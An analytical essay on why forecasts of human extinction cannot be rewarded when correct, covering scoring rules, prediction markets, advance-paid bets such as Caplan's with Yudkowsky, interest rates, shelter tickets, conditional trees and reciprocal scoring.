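# Why correct extinction forecasts cannot be rewarded, and what has been tried instead

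## Why a correct extinction forecast cannot be paid

Estimates of the probability of human extinction come from people's judgment, because there are no past cases to count. Forecasting tournaments and prediction markets normally encourage careful judgment by asking for probabilities and rewarding the people who came close once the outcome is known. A forecaster who gives extinction a high probability loses if humanity survives, but can't be rewarded if humanity dies out, because nobody would be left to pay or collect the reward.

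To see how much damage this does, it helps to start with a case where the method works. A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number. The Brier score, which goes back to a 1950 paper by Glenn Brier, is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p and reports g. The expected score is

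p·(1 − g)² + (1 − p)·g²

and this is smallest at g = p. Someone who believes 10% and reports 10% expects a score of 0.09. Reporting 0 raises that to 0.10, and reporting 30% raises it to 0.13. In general, a report that strays from the belief costs an extra (g − p)² on average.

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters expect their best score when they report their true belief. Many natural-looking rules are not proper. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a score equal to the probability a person placed on whatever happened. If the question is whether a fair die will land on six, someone who answers 5% averages 0.80, while someone who honestly answers 17% averages 0.72. Metaculus, an online platform where forecasters compete mainly for points and reputation, instead bases its scores on the logarithm of the probability placed on the actual outcome, which is a proper rule.

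A prediction market also rewards accurate forecasts, but through trading. Its contracts pay a fixed sum, say $1, if an event happens. Traders expect to gain by buying if they think the event is likelier than the price implies, and by selling if they think it is less likely, so people often read a price of 10 cents as a probability of 10%.

Real platforms fall short of this ideal even on everyday questions. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) showed that the scoring rule on Good Judgment Open, another forecasting site, was not proper, and that Metaculus tournaments gave forecasters a reason to distort their probabilities to improve their chances of winning one of the few prizes. Better design can fix these faults. Metaculus changed its tournament scoring in 2024 and describes the new method as essentially proper when a tournament has enough independent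 questions. But even a flawless scoring rule would not make it possible to pay someone for correctly forecasting extinction.

### The reward weight

Let w be the reward weight: how much a reward counts for the forecaster if extinction happens, relative to the same reward if humanity survives. On an ordinary question w is 1. If nobody can collect after extinction, w is 0. In between lie cases where a few people survive, or where the end comes slowly enough for someone to enjoy a payment for a while. The forecaster now minimises

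p·w·(1 − g)² + (1 − p)·g²

Setting the derivative with respect to g to zero gives (1 − p)·g = w·p·(1 − g), and so

g = wp / (wp + 1 − p)

In terms of odds, the forecaster multiplies the true odds of extinction by w and reports the result.

| True belief | Report if w = 1 | Report if w = 0.1 | Report if w = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.1% | 0 |
| 10% | 10% | 1.1% | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 9.1% | 0 |
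| 90% | 90% | 47.4% | 0 |

In the last column, where w = 0, a person who believes 1% and a person who believes 90% give the same answer. This is worse than an underestimate of known size, which could be corrected afterwards, because no correction can separate the two beliefs. Neither person has any financial reason to study the question, since nothing they could learn, short of certainty, would change their best report.

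Switching from the Brier score to another proper rule does not help. The forecaster gives extinction a weight of wp and survival a weight of 1 − p. Dividing each weight by their sum gives two probabilities, and any proper rule rewards the forecaster for reporting those two. The logarithmic score on Metaculus therefore gives the same formula.

A market has the same problem. Suppose a contract with price q pays $1 if extinction occurs by some date, and all money changes hands at settlement. The buyer gains 1 − q if extinction occurs and loses q otherwise, but the gain counts only w as much as usual. A buyer who believes extinction has probability p therefore breaks even when w·p·(1 − q) = (1 − p)·q, which makes q equal to wp/(wp + 1 − p). The seller's gains and losses are reversed, so the seller breaks even at the same price. If every trader believes the probability is 10% and has a w of 0.1,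 the contract trades at about 1.1 cents and no trader expects to profit by moving the price. (A buyer who pays up front, with money they could have enjoyed before extinction, will pay at most wp, or 1 cent.) Traders can also buy in the hope of reselling at a higher price before the date, but that gain depends on finding later buyers, who face the same settlement.

### When unlikely scoring is harmless

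Most forecasts are never scored, but this by itself doesn't remove the incentive to be honest. If the organiser checks the outcome with probability v, whatever the outcome is, the expected penalty is v times the ordinary one, so the same report minimises both. Lehmann (2025) gives an example in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, a review of ways to reward answers that nobody can check. An organiser can get honest forecasts of which of ten scientific studies would replicate, even if only one replication ever takes place.

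A tiny probability of payment, v, is harmless only if it is the same whether or not the event happens. If the organiser pays out with probability v₁ when the event happens and v₀ when it does not, the reward weight is v₁/v₀. Extinction reduces this weight to zero because it makes v₁ zero without changing v₀.

Lehmann's review sorts questions that a questioner cannot immediately check into four classes. In one, only the respondent ever sees the truth, as when a patient in a drug trial reports side effects. In another, the respondent saw something that nobody can observe any more, such as a crime that a police officer has to reconstruct from witnesses. A third class consists of ordinary short-term forecasts, where the questioner will learn the answer later. In the remaining class, observing the truth makes the rewards meaningless. Lehmann gives two examples of this class, a global catastrophe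 and a manager who asks for the probability that the firm will go bankrupt next quarter and pays after the quarter ends. A bankrupt firm pays nobody, so the respondent has a strong incentive to answer zero whatever the real risk.

The bankruptcy case is easier to fix because the manager can deposit the fee with a bank outside the firm. No bank or other institution would survive extinction to pay the forecaster.

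### Collection, delay and rarity

People who distrust extinction forecasts often conflate three independent complaints: nobody can collect on a correct one, the wait is long, and the event is rare. A volcanic eruption of a size seen once in ten thousand years is rare, but the winner of a bet on it can still collect. A bet on the world's population in 2100 has only the problem of a long wait.

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. This holds for rare events too, but the expected penalty for misreporting can be very small. Someone who believes 1% and reports 0 worsens their expected Brier score by only 0.0001. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend logarithmic scores for this reason, since a forecaster who calls an event impossible can never recover from the penalty if it happens.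 But that penalty can't be applied after extinction, because no forecasters would be left.

*Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses*, a forum post about using betting markets to guide policy, treats the rarity of catastrophes as the main problem and the difficulty of collecting winnings as a lesser one. People who greatly overestimate a catastrophe's probability and bet accordingly lose money bit by bit, while people who underestimate it lose nothing until the catastrophe happens. The post also points out that many such disasters would leave survivors or unfold slowly, so markets might not collapse at once. That is a fair reason to think that w, the value of money in a catastrophe relative to its value otherwise, is above zero, but collection is still a serious problem. Even at w = 0.1, which seems generous for money in a collapsing world, someone who believes the risk is 10% would bet as if it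 were 1.1%.

Delay is a separate problem, and it can leave a price too high. If a contract on extinction by the end of 2100 trades at 4 cents, a trader who is certain that humanity will survive can buy "no" at 96 cents and receive $1 at settlement. The gain is about 4.2% over 74 years, or roughly 0.055% a year. A trader who could earn 3% a year elsewhere should pay no more than about 11 cents today for a certain dollar at the end of 2100, so there is no financial reason to correct the price. Holding "no" also ties up 96 cents per contract, compared with 4 cents for "yes".

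Much shorter waits produce the same effect. For months, "no" traded at around 96 cents on the betting site Polymarket's contract on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, found the same pattern in a large set of market transactions. Prices matched actual frequencies reasonably well near expiry, but for distant events they were significantly biased, with unlikely events priced too high. Polymarket and its rival Kalshi have since begun to offer interest on open positions, which should reduce this distortion, but nobody could collect the payout on a correct extinction forecast.

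One distortion raises the price of an extinction contract and the other lowers it, and it is impossible to tell from the price alone which is stronger. The contract might trade at four cents if traders think extinction by 2100 is impossible but will not lock up 96 cents for 74 years to bet against it. It might also trade at four cents if they put the chance at 30% and give money after extinction a tenth of its normal weight.

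### Whether forecasters respond to the timing of rewards

All this assumes that forecasters notice their incentives, and they may not, particularly when the reward is points on a website. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (Hoga and Lehmann, 2026) used Metaculus data to test a related assumption, that forecasters skew their forecasts when one outcome would bring the reward sooner.

Hoga and Lehmann's theoretical example is a best-of-three series in which Alice leads 1–0. Alice can win the series in the second match or the third, while Bob can win it only in the third. A forecaster who prefers earlier rewards cares slightly more about the score if Alice wins in the second match, and so reports too high a probability that she wins the series. If the players are evenly matched, the true probability is 75%, but a forecaster who values a reward after the second match 10% more than the same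 reward after the third should report about 76.2%. The formula is the same as the one for extinction, except that w is slightly above 1 instead of near 0. They base the general result on a lemma, published by the statistician Dennis Lindley in 1982, that multiplying a proper score by a factor that differs between outcomes generally makes it improper.

Some Metaculus questions resolve on a fixed date, such as whether a party will control the US Senate after an election. Others can resolve early. The question of whether Joe Biden would withdraw from the presidential race before a certain day could resolve "yes" at any time, but "no" only at the deadline. Metaculus already keeps forecasters from gaining on such questions by starting near 100% and drifting down. If a question resolves early, they score zero for the remaining days, and those days still count in the average. But forecasters still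 get their points sooner if the event happens, which matters to those who are impatient.

Hoga and Lehmann classified by hand the 2,005 yes-or-no questions available in August 2024. Of these, 775 had fixed dates and 798 had open dates, meaning they could resolve early only if the event happened. The main analysis covers 202 forecasters who had made enough forecasts on both kinds of question. When these people gave a fixed-date event a 25% chance, it happened 23.2% of the time. When they gave an open-date event a 25% chance, it happened 17.1% of the time.

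The two sets of questions also differ in other ways that could affect the comparison. For example, election questions mostly have fixed dates, while questions about technology, geopolitics and disease are more often open. Hoga and Lehmann therefore reweighted the forecasts to balance the topics, and compared each forecaster's open-date answers with the same person's fixed-date answers. After these adjustments, the slope of the line relating actual frequencies to forecasts was still 0.129 lower for open-date events (standard error 0.012). An event that happens 30% of the time would get an average forecast of 32.9% with a fixed date and 36.4% with an open one. Keeping only each person's first or last forecast on a question made little difference.

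The gap looks real, but its precision is probably overstated because the 202 forecasters answered many of the same questions and so shared the same lucky and unlucky outcomes. The cause is less certain. Hoga and Lehmann acknowledge that they cannot distinguish impatience from a cognitive bias with their data, since people may overrate the chance that something dramatic will happen before a deadline. As evidence against this alternative, they cite questions where only "no" can arrive early, such as whether Germany would win the 2018 World Cup. Impatience should push those forecasts down, and on average they were too low compared with fixed-date ones. But there were only 197 such questions, most of them about competitions, and Hoga and Lehmann describe the pattern as less clear-cut.

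They also suspect that their estimate understates how much impatience could affect forecasts, because people like to be honest and because the median forecast in the sample covered only 118 days. That may be true of long-range questions in general. But the regression offers little support either way for the low probabilities typical of extinction forecasts, because its two fitted lines cross at a forecast of about 7% and the upward shift disappears below that point.

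Impatience raises forecasts of other open-date events because an early "yes" brings an early reward. A "yes" on extinction by 2100 brings no reward at all, so a preference for early payment does not raise that forecast. A cognitive bias needs no payout, so if one lies behind the Metaculus gap, it could inflate extinction forecasts as well.

### Honesty, reputation and the wish to prevent disaster

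The main objection to this argument is that forecasters care about more than minimising their scores. Many also want to tell the truth, look competent today, and see humanity survive, and these motives apply even before the question resolves.

The model can include a dislike of lying. Suppose that misreporting immediately lowers the forecaster's utility by h·(g − p)², and that w is zero. The best report is then hp/(h + 1 − p). For someone who believes 10%, an h of 1 gives a report of 5.3% and an h of 9 gives 9.1%. The report gets closer to the belief as the dislike of lying grows relative to the reward for a good score. The long wait weakens that reward, because points that arrive in 2100 are worth almost nothing to someone forecasting now, so even a mild dislike of lying should keep the report close to the belief. Forecasters may therefore be less likely to deliberately shade their reports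 on a Metaculus extinction question than in a well-funded market.

However, an honest forecaster may still make little effort, and can sincerely report a number after thinking about it for thirty seconds. As Lehmann notes, even reporting one's own belief accurately takes some work, and a forecaster who cares only about the reward has no reason to do unrewarded work, however little it is.

Forecasters do gain reputation for effort, but how much they gain depends on what other people think of the forecast now, and those people cannot check it either. A low estimate is safer among colleagues who find talk of extinction silly, but it may be risky among those who have built careers on the danger.

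Wanting to prevent disaster can make forecasts less accurate. Karger and colleagues predict that people who see the threats as imminent will be the most inclined to overstate them, and to deny doing so, because they think the stakes justify it. If they are right, this would push forecasts up, offsetting some of the incentive to understate a risk when a correct extinction forecast has zero reward weight. They would still use proper scoring rules and let policymakers decide how cautious to be once they have unbiased numbers.

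*Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 1999) shows that an expert's other stakes in an event can distort the probabilities they report when each extra dollar is not worth the same to them. One remedy is to find experts with no stake in the event, but everyone has a stake in extinction. Another is to pay experts for what they would lose by reporting honestly. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) works out what to pay someone who cares which decision follows from the forecast, so that the payment and their own interest together form a proper scoring rule. The questioner cannot in general ensure a truthful report this way without knowing what the expert wants. The payment must also depend on the outcome, and no one could collect it after extinction.

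The objection defeats the claim that extinction forecasts must be too low, but it fails against another version of the argument. The reward-weight formula gives the best report for someone who cares only about the score. Few people fit that description, though there are anecdotes of some who do. A reader commenting on the newsletter post *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience* recalls bettors against extinction from AI explaining themselves with the words "free internet points, if I'm wrong I'm dead". This second-hand remark about a few bettors doesn't show how common the attitude is or how far it moves an average.

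The objection does not refute the claim that the usual incentive for accuracy is missing. A forecaster who is careless or biased about next year's inflation gets a worse score. A forecaster who understates the risk of extinction faces no penalty if it happens, so the accuracy of published forecasts depends on motives that no scoring rule controls.

Measuring the resulting bias directly would require knowing forecasters' private beliefs or observing the outcome, but an experimenter could study it using ordinary questions. Some forecasters would be paid whether or not an event happened, and others only if it didn't, and the experimenter would compare the two groups' reports. The second group would face the same incentives as extinction forecasters, but the outcomes of their questions could be observed.

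## Bets paid in advance and proxy questions

Someone who expects extinction can still gain from a bet if they are paid in advance. The optimist pays the pessimist today, and the pessimist repays a larger sum later if humanity still exists. The pessimist can then spend the money before the extinction they expect, and repayment is due only if people are alive to collect it.

The best-known bet of this kind is between Bryan Caplan, an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who fears that AI will destroy humanity. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 in January 2017, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control ends the world before 1 January 2030 (Caplan 2017). Caplan wins if biological humans are still walking the Earth then. He would have offered the same odds on the world ending from any cause, since he couldn't collect if it did.

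Suppose the borrower could otherwise earn a real return of 2%, so that $1 now is worth as much as $1.29 in 2030. A borrower who gives extinction a probability of p gets $100 now and expects to repay $200 with probability 1 − p. The two sides balance when

100 × 1.02¹³ = (1 − p) × 200

which makes p about 35%. But this figure depends heavily on the rate of return.

| Real return per year | Break-even probability of extinction |
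|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 4% | 17% |
| 5.5% | about 0 |

Caplan regards the deal as "primarily a bet that annualized real interest rates stay below 5.5%", because $100 invested at that rate would double by 2030 without any bet.

### Why the bet doesn't reveal a probability

Commenting on Caplan's announcement, the economist Scott Sumner asked how the bet differed from any other loan, since nobody would repay a mortgage after the end of the world either. This is a serious problem for the 35% figure. Someone who can borrow $100 until 2030 at 2% above inflation will owe $129 instead of the bet's $200, and won't have to repay it if humanity dies out, so the ordinary loan is better however likely extinction is. Similarly, a lender who would otherwise have invested the $100 until 2030 would lose those savings in an extinction anyway, so the bet beats saving at any p below 100%, as long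 as the borrower repays. The 35% threshold makes sense only for a lender who would otherwise spend the money now, or a borrower who would otherwise go without it.

The bet may still offer something the loan market doesn't, since few banks would make an unsecured loan with a single repayment 13 years later. Banks avoid such loans because borrowers default, and Caplan faces the same risk. If a lender sees a one-in-five chance that the borrower won't pay even if humanity survives, the lender's break-even probability falls from 35% to 19%. Another reader of Caplan's post suspected that Yudkowsky's credit risk was connected to his views on AI. Someone who is sure the world will end by 2030 has little reason to set aside $200 for that year.

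People who need cash have a reason to take the bet that has nothing to do with extinction. A borrower who discounts the future at 10% a year would take the $100 even if certain that humanity would survive.

Yudkowsky commented that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each in 2016, and that he also wanted to use Caplan's winning streak to help humanity survive. He stressed that the bet did not necessarily reflect a strong view about the probability. So even the most famous bet on human extinction doesn't show that Yudkowsky put the probability above 35%.

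In *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026), Caplan announced a second bet, with Greg Colburn, who received $250 and will owe $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives until 2030. The real interest rate is more than 19%, so if Colburn could earn 2% elsewhere, he breaks even when the probability of the world ending before 2030 is about 46%. Accepting these terms is better evidence of pessimism, because someone who only wanted a loan could more easily find a cheaper one. Caplan also says he has never met an "AI doomer" who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy the final years, as he thinks they would if they took their own view seriously. That is a fair challenge to someone nearly certain of doom, but someone who puts the risk at 30% still expects a 70% chance of having to live with the debt.

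### Interest rates as a forecast

If a bet on extinction is a kind of loan, the price of ordinary loans might already contain a forecast. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that it does. They start from a standard equation for the real interest rate:

r = ρ + σg

Here g is the expected growth of consumption, σ measures how much people want to keep their consumption steady over time, and ρ is the rate at which they discount the future, which includes the chance that they won't live to see it. People who expect to die soon have less reason to save, and interest rates rise when there is less money to borrow. An extinction risk of 1% a year should therefore add roughly one percentage point to r. A steady risk that reached 35% over 13 years would raise a 2% rate to about 5.5%, the rate implied by Yudkowsky's bet.

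Rapid growth would also raise real interest rates, since people who expect to be rich have little reason to save. In an earlier forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish calculated that a jump in growth from 2% to 30% a year would raise the real rate from 3% to 31%. The 30-year real rate in the United States was 1.6% at the end of 2022. They concluded that markets either were badly wrong or expected neither explosive growth nor extinction within 30 to 50 years.

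The evidence on growth comes from many countries, but Chow and colleagues found essentially no empirical work on existential risk and real rates, so they turned to studies of individuals. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS therapy lengthened their lives. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies make it plausible that people who expect to die young invest less in the future, but they don't show whether bond prices anticipate the death of everyone.

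The main reply is that a trader may not profit from correctly predicting extinction. A trader who knows that humanity will die out in 2030 can bet on higher interest rates by selling borrowed long-term bonds and hoping to buy them back more cheaply. This pays off only if rates rise while there is still time to spend the profit, which requires many other savers to become convinced of the danger well before the end. The trader could also stop saving and spend everything, but one person's spending won't move the world's bond markets.

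A few well-informed traders can normally correct a price because they expect to profit when events prove them right. Extinction removes that reward, which leaves interest rates closer to an opinion poll of savers. This argument is weaker if the danger builds up visibly or a few years of very fast growth come first, since rates could then rise in time for early traders to profit.

Economists also disagree about which way rates should move. Chow and colleagues still argue, in a paper since retitled *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* (2026), that both growth and extinction risk push rates up. But in a model by Caleb Maresca of New York University, growth rises from 2% to 11% while the risk-free rate falls to near zero. The model's abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026).

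Recent data don't fit well with the idea that expecting advanced AI raises real interest rates. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, report that many estimates of the long-run real rate in the United States have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. But across the three-day windows around major AI releases, each of their four estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, also found that bond yields fell around 30 releases between November 2022 and December 2025. The drops were concentrated around releases that coincided with Metaculus forecasters expecting general AI sooner.

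In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, the drop in yields around the average release implies a fall of about 0.1 percentage points in the annual probability of either an existential disaster or such abundance that money stops mattering. A fall in expected consumption growth would also explain the drop in yields.

They also devised a check specific to extinction, which compares ordinary government bonds with inflation-protected ones. Both are worthless once everyone is dead, so a change in extinction risk alone would move their prices by the same proportion and leave the ratio between them unchanged. The ratio did shift for long-dated bonds, which suggests that something besides extinction risk affected prices, though the shift was only marginally significant. Because so many other things influence interest rates, a low rate is weak evidence that extinction is unlikely.

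### Tickets to a shelter

In *Refuge Markets*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson proposed trading tickets that admit the holder to a shelter on a particular date. The tickets would be most valuable during the disaster itself, and people who foresaw it would be rewarded with a place in the shelter.

Some tickets would be valid only after a particular event, such as the United States and Russia breaking off diplomatic relations. Hanson would sell matching tickets to a holiday resort. The price of the resort ticket should rise with the chance of the diplomatic break, while the price of the shelter ticket should also rise with the chance that a disaster follows. As a rough approximation,

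resort price = P(break) × value of a holiday

shelter price = P(break) × P(disaster given break) × value of shelter

Dividing the second price by the first removes P(break) and much of the effect of interest rates and general wealth. In *Compare Refuge, Resort*, Hanson proposed subsidising a market maker to trade one kind of ticket directly for the other. The ratio still depends on how much a place in a shelter is worth to someone whose life is in danger, which nobody knows precisely, so it is better for tracking whether the risk is rising than for measuring its level.

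Tickets also lose value if holders might not reach the shelter in time or the staff might turn them away. *Bets on an Extreme Future* points out that the scheme applies only to futures in which shelters help. If a disaster kills the people inside too, the ticket is worthless and the reward weight is zero again. Ticket prices could therefore reveal something about a nuclear war or pandemic that some people survive, but very little about a disaster that kills everyone.

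Stuart Armstrong doubts that such a market would work well even for survivable disasters. In *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses*, he argues that traders could keep making the same mistake for decades, and that even when a disaster proves the optimists wrong, they suffer only if the shelters honour their tickets and people outside fare worse. He would rather have markets in near misses, such as a large meteor passing between the Earth and the Moon, a conventional war between nuclear powers, or an accident in a biology laboratory. These events happen more than once and leave people alive to collect their winnings, so careless optimists and careless pessimists would both lose money regularly.

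### From near misses to extinction

Whether a near miss will happen is a proxy question, one that people can settle soon and whose answer should bear on a question they can't settle. Its usefulness depends on how well people understand the connection between the two questions.

Armstrong's meteor is an unusually good case for a proxy question. If we ignore gravity, an object passing at random within the Moon's distance of the Earth has about a 1 in 3,600 chance of hitting the Earth, which is the ratio of the area of the Earth's disc to that of a disc whose radius is the distance to the Moon. Counting near misses therefore gives a fair estimate of the rate of impacts. No such calculation connects laboratory accidents to a pandemic that kills everyone. It can even be unclear whether a near miss should raise or lower the estimated risk, because a crisis that ends peacefully might be evidence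 that the world is fragile or that its safeguards work.

Another approach is to extrapolate from smaller disasters of the same kind. Hanson (2007), in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, notes that the severity of many types of disaster seems to follow a power law, in which multiplying the size of a disaster by some factor always divides its frequency by a fixed amount. If wars become ten times rarer whenever the death toll grows a hundredfold, wars that kill 8 billion people would be a tenth as common as wars that kill at least 80 million. If they become a hundred times rarer, the fraction is a hundredth. The extrapolation depends on a rate estimated from much smaller wars, and on the pattern continuing far beyond them. Hanson reports that for both earthquakes and wars, the power law predicts that most of the expected harm comes from events that kill most people on Earth.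 It is hard to see how an earthquake could do that, so the pattern probably fails somewhere outside the data.

Metaculus built its Ragnarök series around catastrophes smaller than extinction. It asks forecasters whether the human population will fall by at least 10% during any five-year period before 2100, what would cause the fall, and whether it would reach 95%. After a 10% fall, there would still be plenty of people to award the points, but forecasters who correctly answer "no" have to wait until 2100 to receive theirs.

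The Metaculus forecasts seemed inconsistent. At one point, the forecast was 1% for more than 95% of humanity being killed by 2100, but 2% for extinction by the same date. Both figures can be right only if there is at least a 1% chance that humanity will die out by 2100 without such a disaster, perhaps through gradual decline, which is hard to imagine in less than a century. In a market, a trader could profit from the gap by buying a contract on the first outcome and selling one on the second. Metaculus users can't trade one question against another, and they have little reason to fix an inconsistency that might not affect their scores until 2100.

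The median forecast in the series was also much higher than the figure Metaculus calculated by weighting users' predictions. Perhaps the more accurate forecasters saw less danger, or perhaps a habit that improves scores on short-term questions, such as betting against dramatic change, leads people to underestimate the risk of extinction. We can't tell which is true from their records on short-term questions.

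### Conditional trees

Karger and colleagues proposed conditional trees as a more systematic way to choose proxies. A tree starts with an event that people can check within a few years and splits the forecast according to whether it happens. Each branch can split again, until the tree reaches the distant outcome.

Their example of a good tree starts with the question of whether AI will score above 70% on the APPS programming test by 2030. If it does, the chance of world economic growth above 15% a year by 2045 is 45%, and if it doesn't, 10%. At the ends of the branches, the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2070 ranges from 1% to 20%. A deliberately bad tree starts with whether the Boston Red Sox will win the 2030 World Series, and the later forecasts are the same either way.

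To compare first questions before anything has happened, Karger and colleagues ask a panel of superforecasters for their conditional probabilities and calculate an Evidence Ratio. For an early event A and a distant outcome X, it is

|mean P(X given A) − mean P(X given not-A)| / (ε + average standard deviation)

The standard deviations measure how much the forecasters disagree within each branch, and ε is a small constant. Suppose the forecasters' average probability of extinction is 10% if A happens and 1% if it doesn't, with standard deviations of 4 and 1 percentage points. The ratio is then about 9/2.5, or 3.6. If the forecasters disagreed three times as much, it would fall to about 1.2.

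The formula leaves out how likely A is. Karger and colleagues deal with this separately by advising teams to avoid questions about events that are very unlikely or that would barely change the long-run risk. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would make nuclear extinction far more likely, but they give it a probability below 0.001%. A naval skirmish in the South China Sea is much more likely but would change the long-run risk very little.

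A high Evidence Ratio means that an event would change the panel's minds and that its members roughly agree on how, but it doesn't mean that they are right. Forecasters who all held the same mistaken theory of how AI might cause a catastrophe would also produce a high ratio. Karger and colleagues accept that there is no objective way to check whether experts are picking good early indicators, and they would use reciprocal scoring to improve the choice.

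### The link that nobody scores

Suppose a forecaster gives A a 20% chance, extinction a 10% chance if A happens, and extinction a 1% chance if it doesn't. The overall probability is

0.20 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.01 = 0.028

or 2.8%. When A resolves, the organiser can score only the 20%. Two other forecasters might agree about A and disagree enormously about extinction.

| P(A) | P(extinction given A) | P(extinction given not-A) | Overall probability |
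|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5% | 0.05% | 0.14% |
| 20% | 10% | 1% | 2.8% |
| 20% | 50% | 5% | 14% |

All three get the same score, although their estimates of extinction risk differ by a factor of 100. Someone with an excellent record on questions like A may still have no idea what A implies for human survival.

Adding steps to the tree helps a little. The organiser can later score forecasts of a second event, B, conditional on A, but only if A happens. The last step is always whether extinction happens, and if it does, nobody will be left to score the forecasts.

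A reader of Caplan's 2017 post described a bet in which the reader paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008 and will receive $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates a superintelligent AI that does not share human values and the world survives. Ignoring interest, the bet breaks even if the probability of that combination is 1%. If a separate, scored forecast put the chance of such an AI at 20%, the break-even chance of survival given the AI would be 5%, which implies a 95% chance of destruction. This improves on a tree with no payment attached to its final step, but it has the same problems with loans and defaults as other bets paid in advance. Someone would also have to judge afterwards whether an AI counted as superintelligent and misaligned.

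Otherwise, support for the links has to come from outside the forecasts. For asteroids, it can come from physics. For pandemics, researchers can study how a disease spreads and how many people could avoid it, which at least tests parts of the chain. Researchers could also build trees that end in events people survive, such as wars or epidemics, and check whether questions with high Evidence Ratios separated the dangerous cases from the safe ones. Karger and colleagues suggest training teams on games like Battleship, in which researchers can compare the players' questions with the best possible ones. Success at either would make a forecaster's judgment about extinction more credible, but relying on it would still mean extrapolating from cases with survivors to one without any.

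*Bets on an Extreme Future* recommends betting on how people will bet later, when they are closer to the event and should know more. Such a bet could pay out in five years, but its accuracy depends on the later bettors, who will have the same trouble collecting their winnings.

*If humanity survives this century, what beta will we retroactively assign*, a market on the play-money forecasting site Manifold, instead pays out after the danger has passed. In 2100, a panel of experts will estimate how likely humanity was to survive from 2024, and the payout will depend on their estimate. They will express it as a Beta distribution, a curve over possible probabilities with two parameters, alpha and beta. Observing one survival adds one to alpha, so the organiser will subtract one from alpha to remove the effect of the panel knowing that humanity survived.

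That correction accounts for humanity's survival, but not for everything else the panel will have learned. Humanity is more likely to survive if AI turns out to be easy to control, and in that case the panel is also more likely to conclude that the risk was always small. If AI turns out to be hard to control, there may be nobody left to serve on the panel. Traders get paid only if humanity survives, so they should predict what experts will believe in that case, and those beliefs will tend to be too reassuring.

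## Reciprocal scoring: paying forecasters to predict each other

Experts can give their opinions now, so an organiser can reward people for predicting those opinions without waiting until 2100. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) turned this idea into a method. The organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records, splits them into separate groups and asks everyone for a forecast. Each person's reward depends on how close they came to the other group's median. The organiser can pay within days, even if the question is about the next century.

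Since the payment doesn't depend on whether humanity survives, the reward weight no longer affects the best report. But the method rewards intersubjective accuracy, which is how well a forecaster predicts other forecasters' answers. Suppose a forecaster puts the probability of extinction at 10% but expects the other group's median to be 2%. If the penalty is the squared gap between her report and that median, her best report is 2%. The reward favours honesty only if she expects the median to be close to her own belief.

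### Earlier schemes that reward agreement

In 1936 the economist John Maynard Keynes compared investing to a newspaper competition in which readers choose the prettiest faces from a page of photographs, and the prize goes to the reader whose picks are closest to the average choice. A sensible entrant ignores her own taste and guesses what the others will pick, knowing that they are doing the same.

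Output agreement rewards people when their answers match. Lehmann traces it to a 2004 computer game by Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish, in which two strangers labelled the same picture and scored if they chose the same word. The game produced useful labels cheaply, but it discouraged players from using knowledge that others might lack. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to type "lynx", because her partner probably won't know the species.

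Proxy scoring rules compare each forecast with a combination of other people's forecasts, such as their mean. A combined forecast is usually more accurate than a typical individual one, so forecasters may reasonably treat it as a stand-in for the truth. Reciprocal scoring is similar but uses the median forecast of a separate group.

Under the Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004, people answer a multiple-choice question and predict how everyone else will answer it. Answers that are more common than people predicted earn a high score. Under strong assumptions, including that everyone starts with the same beliefs, a person can do no better than to answer honestly if everyone else does. The formula is so hard to explain that most experimenters just told participants that honest answers would earn the most. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and concludes that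 it reliably improves accuracy, though this is only weak evidence about the truth serum itself.

### Why truth is only one possible outcome

Karger and colleagues illustrate the main difficulty with an example. Three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer 0 with little effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. All three win a large prize if their answers match, and otherwise they get nothing.

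If everyone says 0, anyone who switches to 500 million loses the prize, so nobody switches. The same holds if everyone says 100 million or 500 million. Each of these outcomes is an equilibrium, meaning nobody can win more by changing only their own answer. The prize is the same in all three, so the forecasters would be better off agreeing on 0 and skipping the work.

To single out 500 million, Karger and colleagues assume that Anna always works hard and that Bob and Charlie know at least one of the three works hard. They also assume that the prize is large enough to be worth the work, and that anyone who works hard expects other hard workers to reach the same answer. Bob and Charlie then can't win by saying 0, because Anna will never say 0.

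They conclude that 500 million is the only remaining equilibrium, and that this would still be true with a million forecasters. But by the paper's own definition, it is also an equilibrium if Anna says 500 million while Bob and Charlie both say 0. Neither Bob nor Charlie can win by switching alone, because the other's 0 would still prevent a match.

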